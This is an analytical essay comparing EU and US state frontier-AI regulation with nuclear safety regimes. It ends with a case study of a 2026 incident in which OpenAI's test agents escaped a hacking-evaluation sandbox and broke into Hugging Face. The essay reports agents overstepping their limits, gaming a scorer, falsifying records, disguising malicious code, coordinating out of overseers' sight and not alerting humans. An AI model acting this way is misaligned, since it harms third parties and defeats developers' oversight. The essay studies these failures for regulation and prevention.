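The company first lists the risks, which must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour; and loss of control, when humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It must also look for other risks, such as major accidents, but may drop them if it concludes that they are not systemic. Accidents are therefore less firmly covered than misuse and loss of control, although the weapons category includes accidents as well as attacks.

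When the company draws up this list, it has to consider many possible sources of risk, which mix all three causes. They include the model's tendency to invent facts, its misalignment with human intent, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse it.

The company then writes scenarios for each risk. In a cyberattack scenario, a criminal might use the model to break into a hospital's computers. The model might also break in without being told to, either to get more computing power or because it mistakes the hospital's network for a practice target. The company decides how many scenarios are appropriate. It has to consider whether one risk could trigger another, but no rule specifically requires a scenario in which a criminal exploits the model's unwanted tendencies.

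For every risk, the Code requires testers to draw out as much of the model's capability as the relevant malicious users could, and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. A test of whether the model could help a terrorist must therefore take misalignment into account. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most of these tests, and usually requires outside testers as well as the company's own.

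The company must also estimate the probability and severity of harm for every risk, including those that depend on attackers. Nuclear security analysts assume an attack instead of estimating its probability. The Code makes the company's task easier by allowing estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", instead of numbers.

Words cause trouble at the next step, where the company has to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable as well as each risk separately. Suppose it rates all four risks "unlikely". If that means a chance of one in 1,000 for each, the chance that at least one of them leads to a catastrophe is no more than 0.4%. If it means one in ten and the risks are independent, the chance is

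$$1-(1-0.1)^4\approx 0.34$$

The same four ratings could describe a remote danger or odds of one in three.

The company defines tiers, which are measurable levels of ability, to judge each of the four risks. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for protections that might fail. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

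Tiers suit misuse fairly well, because a model that cannot design a dangerous virus cannot help someone else design one. They suit loss of control less well, because two models may be equally able to evade their monitors while only one tends to try. The company may consider such tendencies but does not have to. For accidents, the tiers could even rank models in the wrong order, since a less capable model may make more mistakes. The Code allows other criteria for risks outside the four, so the company could judge accident risk by a model's error rate.

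All four risks go through the same kind of test, but the company sets a separate pass mark for each. The Code has no common limit on harm like the radiation dose that the NRC wants to use for both accidents and attacks.

### Safety measures, security measures and the attacker's budget

The European Commission's Code separates safety measures from security measures. Safety measures change what the model does or who can use it, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and limiting access to vetted users. Security measures stop people from stealing the model or tampering with it. The division does not depend on whether somebody intends harm, so a filter meant to stop a would-be bomb maker is a safety measure. The Code's division resembles Khlaaf's, which follows the direction of the harm.

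For security, the company must state which attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a government, whom the Code describes much as a nuclear regulator describes a design basis threat. They are roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and the equipment for major cyberattacks, but no access to the company when they start. The company must also consider any other attackers it expects, so it decides for itself whether to prepare for a foreign government.

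The attackers must also include insiders, and the Code counts AI models as well as people as insiders. An engineer who copies a model's weights for a competitor is an insider threat, as is one who leaks them by accident, or a model that copies its own weights to an outside computer. These threats need different safeguards, since background checks may keep out a dishonest engineer, while a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model, makes it harder for the model to get out.

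The Code specifies the thief's budget in euros, but it has no comparable description of a user who tries to get harmful help from the model, such as help building a weapon. It requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" without saying how many attempts to get past a filter they must survive, which could be 300 or 30,000. Testers have to match the skills of the malicious users in the company's own scenarios, so a company whose scenarios include only unskilled users could test its filter only against unskilled attempts.

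A company does not need the security measures if somebody has already published a more capable downloadable model. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would do better to download the public model. It makes less sense for a model that might sabotage the company's work, because that model may have access to the company's computers even if the more capable public one does not. Google's framework avoids this problem by considering rival models only when it assesses misuse.

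The Code also promotes a single "healthy risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions and nobody punishes them for reporting a risk to the authorities. The company also has to run integrity tests on its staff to check its defences against insiders. Both are reasonable, but they can conflict, as they can at a nuclear plant. An engineer who accidentally copied the weights to the wrong laptop may hesitate to report it if she expects to become a suspect.

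### Repeated assessment and a single report

Companies can find many conflicts between measures by repeating the assessment. If a company finds a risk unacceptable and adds a protection, it has to start again from the list of risks rather than recheck only the risk it was trying to reduce. *EU AI code safety*, a commentary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the process continues until every identified risk is acceptable.

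This works somewhat like the NRC's interface rule. Suppose the company trains its model on examples of deception to teach it not to deceive. The model may instead learn to deceive less obviously, which would make its deception harder for monitors to detect. The Code uses almost this example when it requires companies to report the limits of their safety measures. It also recognises a conflict between testing a model and preventing its theft, because testers need deep access to the model and each person with that access could leak it. The company has to give testers this access and protect the model while they use it.

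The requirement is weaker than the NRC's rule in one respect. A nuclear plant has to check each change for conflicts before making it, but an AI company that has released its model has to reassess the risks before a change only if there is good reason to think the change seriously weakens the case for the release. An unexpected conflict may therefore go unnoticed until the next regular assessment. The Code requires one at least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed.

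The company finally puts everything into one report for the European AI Office, which assesses whether providers comply. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It also describes its safety and security measures and gives the test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test. It includes any available reports from outside testers.

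The Code provides for two versions of a joint report on accidents and attacks, so that its most sensitive pages need not make the whole report secret. The AI Office gets the full report, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove. Where a public summary is needed to assess or reduce the risks, the company publishes one without details that would help an attacker. The summary may have too little detail for outside researchers to check the company's reasoning, but they would at least know which risks it examined.

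The company must deliver the full report by the time it releases the model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and take up to 15 more business days to deliver the full one. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for the AI Office's response before releasing the model. The company has promised not to release a model with unacceptable risks, but it decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

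### One threshold and three routes to it

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on the same subject. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The laws apply to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and place most duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

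AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the definition of catastrophic risk that the other two states adopted. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
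- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

The threshold is the same for all three. Fifty-one deaths count equally whether a terrorist used the model to make a weapon or the model escaped its developer's control. The states therefore use a single criterion for harm, whereas the EU's Code leaves each company to set a separate one for each risk.

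But the harm counts only if it comes by one of the three routes, and some serious cases seem to fit none of them. A gang might use a model to attack a power company, approve every step and do $2 billion of damage. The gang is supervising the model, so the attack does not obviously fit the second route, and it involves no weapon of the listed kinds. The wording is ambiguous, though, and a court might decide that supervision by criminals is not meaningful oversight, or that a model prompted to ignore its restrictions has evaded its developer's control. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to consider the same attack as an ordinary case of cyber offence.

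An honest mistake fits these categories even less well. If the power grid system in Google DeepMind's example burned out its line and the blackout did $2 billion of damage, the system would not have built a weapon or escaped anyone's control. It would not have committed murder or theft either, since those crimes normally require intent. California's legislature wrote in its findings that AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions". Its examples were hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so by "malfunctions" it may have meant mainly loss of control.

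There is a case for leaving mistakes out, as Shah and colleagues did, and a legislature might think the law on defective products can deal with them. But leaving them out means a developer could comply fully with the state laws without analysing what happens when its model is simply wrong.

The laws also exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from other sources, so a developer need not count a model's help to a terrorist who could have found the same information in a library. This exclusion matters for misuse but hardly at all for loss of control, which does not depend on what information is public.

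### Reporting an incident before anyone knows its cause

The state laws use a second definition for the incidents that developers must report. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's four kinds of "critical safety incident". An engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, repeats them too.

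A developer must report four kinds of incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The second is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

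When nobody has been harmed, the state laws require developers to report only deception by the model. If a thief copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt. The states therefore require early warning of misalignment but not of misuse. The EU's Code does nearly the opposite, as a few cases show. The entries for the state laws are based on the most natural reading of the texts, not on court rulings.

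| Event | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days |
| A model secretly disables its monitors, and nobody is hurt | Report, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No fixed deadline, unless this amounts to a serious security breach |
| A model escapes human control and injures one person seriously | Report | Report within 15 days, or five if it also breaches security |
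| A user plans a shooting with a model's help and kills three people | No report | Report within ten days |
| A model gives mistaken medical advice, and one patient dies | No report | Report within ten days |

The Code's reporting deadlines depend mostly on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period begins when the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events, but the root-cause analysis can come later. The company must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

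In the states, by contrast, whether the developer has to report an incident often depends on its cause. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records and a patient is harmed as a result, the developer must report it if people had lost control of the agent, but probably doesn't have to if an employee gave the agent a careless instruction. New York and Illinois require the report within 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe a reportable incident has occurred, and California requires it within 15 days of discovery. All three states require the developer to warn the appropriate authority within 24 hours if a reportable incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

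Three days may be too short to establish what an AI agent was doing. At Doel 4, the loss of oil looked at first like a technical fault, and the investigators had a valve to examine. A developer that is unsure whether it lost control has an incentive to remain unsure, because its duty begins only once it has a reasonable belief. A deadline that depends on the harm weakens this incentive, and the authorities get the facts they need first.

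The Code's approach has a drawback too. The AI Office may receive many reports of deaths in which a model played only a small part, while a company could leave the secret disabling of monitors for a later update to its report. A law could use both triggers, requiring reports of serious harm from any cause and of a few events, such as stolen weights or deception of the developer, that reveal a danger before the harm occurs.

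Developers at other companies may learn little from these incidents. The three states keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting with California in 2027. This is closer to the secrecy of nuclear security than to the openness of nuclear safety, and it applies even to incidents whose details would not help an attacker.

### Filing a form, passing an audit and getting a licence

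The state laws rely more on disclosure than on licensing. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. California's governor had earlier vetoed SB 1047, a much broader bill from the 2024 session.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies protections, secures its weights and responds to incidents. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may not make materially false statements about either. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and the state does not have to agree that they are low enough.

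New York and Illinois do have one requirement that looks like a licence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a model in New York. The engrossed Illinois bill goes further in its wording and bars large developers from doing any of these things without a current statement and a paid fee.

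The statement, however, contains no hazard analysis. In New York, it lists the company's names, addresses, certain owners and contacts for the government. The IAEA's registration, a lighter alternative to a full licence, still involves a safety assessment. A developer in New York can register without any assessment of its models, so the state can't use the registration to judge how likely an accident is.

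Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor can see unredacted documents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, adds that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

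The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. A developer might analyse fraud in one office and misalignment in another, as its framework promised, and never notice a failure that combines them, such as the earlier example of an agent that pays invoices and invents a manager's approval when a thief writes "urgent". The developer could still pass the audit because it followed its framework. A licensing authority would have to judge whether the framework was good enough.

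The state laws cover models used inside the company, which a licence for public release would miss. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model gets round their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about dangers that may not be made public, as a nuclear regulator can, but unlike a nuclear regulator it cannot approve or forbid the use beforehand.

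Turning these duties into a licence would take many specialists. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If they are right, about 170 models would cross the threshold in the three years from 2027 to 2030, or more than one a week. An authority that repeated the tests for the EU's four risks for each model, at 20 business days per risk, would need about 20 teams working all year.

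An authority could reduce the work by relying on outside testers, or by approving a new model that was no more dangerous than one it had already approved. The Code has a similar shortcut, which lets a company skip some steps for a risk if the new model scores no higher than a safe earlier model on relevant tests, raises no materially new risk scenarios and has no known difference that would materially increase the risk. The scores are better evidence about misuse than about misalignment, because a model may be no more capable than its predecessor and still have learned a worse aim. An authority that used the shortcut would therefore need to examine changes in training closely.

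The table compares the Code and the state laws on the five parts of a regime that a government can join.

| Part of the regime | EU Code (voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law) | California, New York and Illinois (binding laws) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion for unacceptable harm | Separate tiers for each risk, set by the company, and a judgement of the overall risk | One threshold for deaths, injuries and damage, but the company decides how much risk of reaching it to accept |
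| List of scenarios | One process, with four compulsory risks and others if they are systemic | Three routes to catastrophe, which largely omit honest mistakes |
| Treatment of likelihood | An estimate for every risk, in words or numbers | The risk must be "foreseeable and material", with no required estimate |
| Choice of measures and review of changes | Safety and security measures listed separately, with a new assessment of all risks if one is unacceptable | The company chooses, and explains major changes to its framework within 30 days; Illinois also requires an audit |
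| Institution and its rules on information | One AI Office gets the full report and the public may get a summary | One main office in each state; public documents with redactions, confidential reports on incidents and internal use |

The EU combines more of its analysis of misuse and loss of control than the states do, while the states combine the two in their definition of harm. The EU and each state have put both risks under one office, so none has to decide which regulator is responsible for a misaligned model. The offices have quite different backgrounds. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois chose an agency that combines emergency management with homeland security. A single regulator may favour its own field here too, because an office with long experience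 of hackers may find it easier to assess the risk from a thief than from a model that deceives its developer.

The state laws may change. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets for an order by President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. According to Crowell & Moring, another executive order created a voluntary federal scheme for frontier models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how much computing power brings a model within its scope. California, New York and Illinois would all let a developer meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard, if the state designates one. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

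## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The EU's Code requires testers to draw out as much of a model's capability as a malicious user could. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test of this kind, meant to measure the danger of misuse, when it lost control of its AI agents, at least temporarily. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

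### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. Each task names a flaw in a target program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without direct access to the internet, but the agents could install software through a package server inside OpenAI's research network.

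According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents had been misusing this server for months. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent could not open some online files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to break into the server to reach them. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a missing file. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

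On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the alarm to the test but advised that the run could continue. The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, closed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, this time through a previously unknown flaw. Two days later, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers, collect more credentials, and copy private code and data.

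Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to a separate intrusion into its own network. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its part in the incident the next day.

OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model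 that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### Breaking in to pass a check that did not exist

Many ExploitGym tasks have no valid solution, because nobody can retrieve the flag through the flaw the task names. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

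Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could have produced the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

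METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as cheating by looking for solutions. These motives overlap. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants. The classifiers judged that about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, so the proportions are rough. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

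The agents' written reasoning also shows that many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

### Attack, failed containment or misalignment

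Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) treats the event as an attack by an outsider. The company knew that AI agents had carried it out, but it assumed that somebody was using them, and that they ran on either a commercial model whose restrictions that person had bypassed or a downloadable model that had none. Misuse was a reasonable guess on the evidence available that week. The company reported the incident to the police. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

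OpenAI (2026) first described the event as a "security incident during model evaluation", which draws attention to the sandbox. By 26 August, OpenAI had also described the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR calls the event a misalignment incident. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

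Misalignment fits best under the definitions used here, since the agents used means that neither their developer nor anyone else wanted. Accidents also contributed, since nobody had meant to set impossible tasks and Hugging Face users had not meant to publish their credentials. "Loss of control" is more debatable. The agents had been acting outside human direction for 12 days before OpenAI linked them to the break-in at Hugging Face. Once staff understood what was happening, they stopped the test quickly, but too late to prevent the break-in.

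The choice of category can affect whether an incident must be reported. California's law does not require a report on a loss of control that injures nobody, though it might require one on the agents' attempts to falsify their records. The EU's Code requires a serious cybersecurity breach to be reported within five days, whatever the agents were trying to do.

OpenAI says that such behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its plan for safety incidents and naming the security and safety staff who must take part. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That rule would have been useful on 27 June, when on-call staff knew which test had caused the alarm but let the test continue.

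### Which protections were off

OpenAI switched off some of its misuse protections for the test because filters that block hacking would have hidden the skill it wanted to measure. Such filters also limit what a misaligned model can do, and METR thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The last column of the table is a judgement about what the test required, not a finding by OpenAI or METR.

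| Protection | State during the test | Did the test need it off or weakened? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous cyber activity | Off | Yes, because they would have flagged ordinary work on the tasks |
| Standing instructions to stay within bounds | Replaced by lighter, general instructions | Probably not, unless they also discouraged permitted methods |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Absent | Probably not, if it blocked only actions aimed outside the task |
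| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Focused on internal coding, not research tests | No, because monitoring alone does not stop a model from solving a task |
| Isolation from the internet | On, but with access to the shared package server | No, though agents needed some way to get software |

OpenAI later estimated how much some of these protections would have helped. Its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked. The company also says its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of these estimates are preliminary, and OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made them. Even so, they suggest that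 OpenAI could have measured its models' hacking ability without giving up so much protection.

The harder problem is that the test measures the same ability that determines how strong the sandbox has to be, so nobody knows beforehand whether the model can break out. In nuclear security, the state first sets the design basis threat and the plant builds its defences to match, but here the attacker's strength isn't known until the test is run.

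Testers can reduce the danger by working in stages. They might start with a few agents, short time limits and no shared services, and relax these limits only after checking the sandbox against the abilities found so far. OpenAI's data give some support for this, since agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason. But short, closed tests may underestimate what a patient attacker with internet access could do, so a regulator who wants a realistic measure of misuse will push for longer, more open ones.

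Misuse protections also hindered the response to the attack. Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, but the models' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, which it ran on its own computers. METR's investigators also encountered OpenAI's filters, until OpenAI gave them a version without filters. A developer that tested its filters only against attackers would not discover that they also delay people responding to an attack.

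### What three analyses might have found beforehand

Any account of what different kinds of hazard analysis would have found before July is a reconstruction, and hindsight makes the hazards look easier to find than they were.

An accident analysis would probably have looked at faulty tasks, overloaded servers and wrong network settings. It could have found two important weaknesses. One was the impossible tasks, although removing them is not simple. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, but OpenAI counted only 22% as unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models solved some "impossible" tasks by unintended routes. An unsolved task may also be merely hard, and hard tasks are needed to tell when a model is more capable.

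The other weakness was that many agents shared one set of credentials for one server. An accident analyst would worry that a server fault could stop every run, as happened on 4 July. But the analyst might assume that software flaws cause trouble at random, and would have no reason to expect thousands of agents to search for those flaws.

A misuse analysis would have covered what a criminal could do with the model after its release, and might also have covered theft of the weights or an employee misusing the unfiltered version. ExploitGym was part of such an analysis. Since the sandbox had no malicious user, the misuse team would have had little reason to treat its own test as a source of danger.

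Analysts doing a joint analysis could have started from the harm, an AI agent breaking into a system, and then checked what would prevent it. Using STPA, they would have mapped the paths between the agents and the internet and found the package server on one of them. They would also have seen that several protections against a dangerous command were missing at the same time.

Analysts doing a joint analysis might still have wrongly approved the same server if they had assumed a single agent with only a few hours to work. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness according to its understanding of the threat at the time. To do better, the analysts would have had to assume many agents that shared their discoveries and could find unknown flaws, and they had much less evidence for that before May.

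### Whether a review of changes would have caught it

The NRC's section 73.58 requires nuclear plants to check changes for conflicts between safety and security before making them. A similar rule for AI developers would have applied when OpenAI switched off its filters, when it put a more persistent model into the test, and when it restarted the test after the repairs.

The first of these reviews would probably have identified the conflict. The people responsible for containment would have learned that the filters would be off, and could have asked for other safeguards to compensate, such as live monitoring or fewer agents. They would have been less likely to find the unknown flaw in the package server, but they did not need to find it if they could have arranged for somebody to notice when an agent got out.

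The restart on 7 July was a better opportunity for a review that included alignment specialists. Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over the server in June, and staff had linked the June activity to an improvised message board. According to METR, OpenAI did approve the restart, so the problem was not a missing approval step. The repairs treated the event as a security fault by removing shared credentials and blocking known routes. Alignment specialists could also have asked why agents were attacking the server and whether they would look for another way in. The first runs after the restart in METR's dataset began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents were on the internet about three hours later.

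Such a review works only if the right people have the facts. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The duty in the nuclear rule to tell the staff concerned is meant to prevent this.

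Anthropic also disclosed incidents in July 2026, which arose from misconfigured evaluations. A reviewer who compares the actual settings with the intended ones before each run has a good chance of finding such a mistake, without having to analyse the model's goals. OpenAI's test largely ran as its designers intended, including the shared server and the missing filters, so a reviewer making the same comparison would have approved it. A rule that covered both companies' incidents would need to require reviewers to examine the design as well as the settings, and to check the settings again whenever someone changed them.

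### Evidence before training

In September 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying safety cases during training instead of waiting until a model is ready for release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. The model behind most of the break-in was never going to be released to the public, so a licence that required a safety case only before release would not have covered it.

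*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed starting earlier. It said developers should be able to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, and it counted training as part of development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was narrower. It applied its assessment of the gravest risks to models deployed outside the company. It covered internal models only in some cases, for risks from their getting round oversight.

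Some of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident developed because training rewarded it, which suggests that a safety case for training would have to address what gets rewarded. In one case OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying machine, changed the time and received a reward. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the runs that produced the research model, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

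A developer would therefore need evidence that its training tasks can be done by permitted means, that it would notice if a model earned rewards in other ways, and that the training environment would contain the model if the model attacked it. This evidence would cover accidents and misalignment. Misuse needs separate evidence, mainly about theft of the weights and employees' access to the model. The developer would also have to update the argument during training, because a model that cannot break out in the first week may be able to in the tenth.

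### How far an agent resembles an insider

The EU's Code counts AI models as possible insiders, and in several ways the July agents behaved like dishonest employees. OpenAI had given them access to the package server for legitimate work, so they did not have to get past an outer barrier. They chose their own methods and changed them when OpenAI blocked one. For example, after OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents that could no longer find the old notes started leaving messages in folder names.

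The agents also concealed some of what they did. METR found that at least 7% of their records contained falsified commands or results, although every example was a small test and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. One agent labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. Similarly, the person who opened the valve at Doel 4 turned its sign to read "closed".

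The comparison is therefore good for designing barriers. A company that would not give a new employee a shared administrator password should not let an agent obtain one. The same measures protect against both: separate credentials, narrow permissions and records that neither can alter.

The comparison is less useful for explaining why the agents acted. Vetting checks people for grudges, debts or violent sympathies, and these agents had none of these. They were not trying to hurt Hugging Face, and some held back from actions that might have damaged its systems. Fear of punishment would not have deterred them much, since several gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others.

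Another difference is that OpenAI's training had rewarded the habits that led to the break-in, whereas an employer usually hires a saboteur without knowing it. That puts more responsibility on the developer, but also gives it better remedies. The owner of a power plant cannot read an employee's thoughts or suspend everyone who resembles him, but OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning, rerun the test with different instructions and change the training. On 25 July it stopped all use of the research model.

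Copies change the numbers. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would find a way out of the sandbox (an invented figure). With 20,000 agents working independently, the chance that at least one gets out is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000}\approx 0.86$$

and after that the others need only read its message. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. A plant that discovers one dishonest technician does not expect nine-tenths of his colleagues to help him.

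This also weakens the four eyes rule, under which staff work in pairs, because a second agent of the same model may have learned the same habits as the first. The agents did sometimes restrain each other. When one asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another refused, saying this would manipulate a real person, but it did not report the plan to anyone at OpenAI. METR had a similar difficulty with its own inquiry. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.
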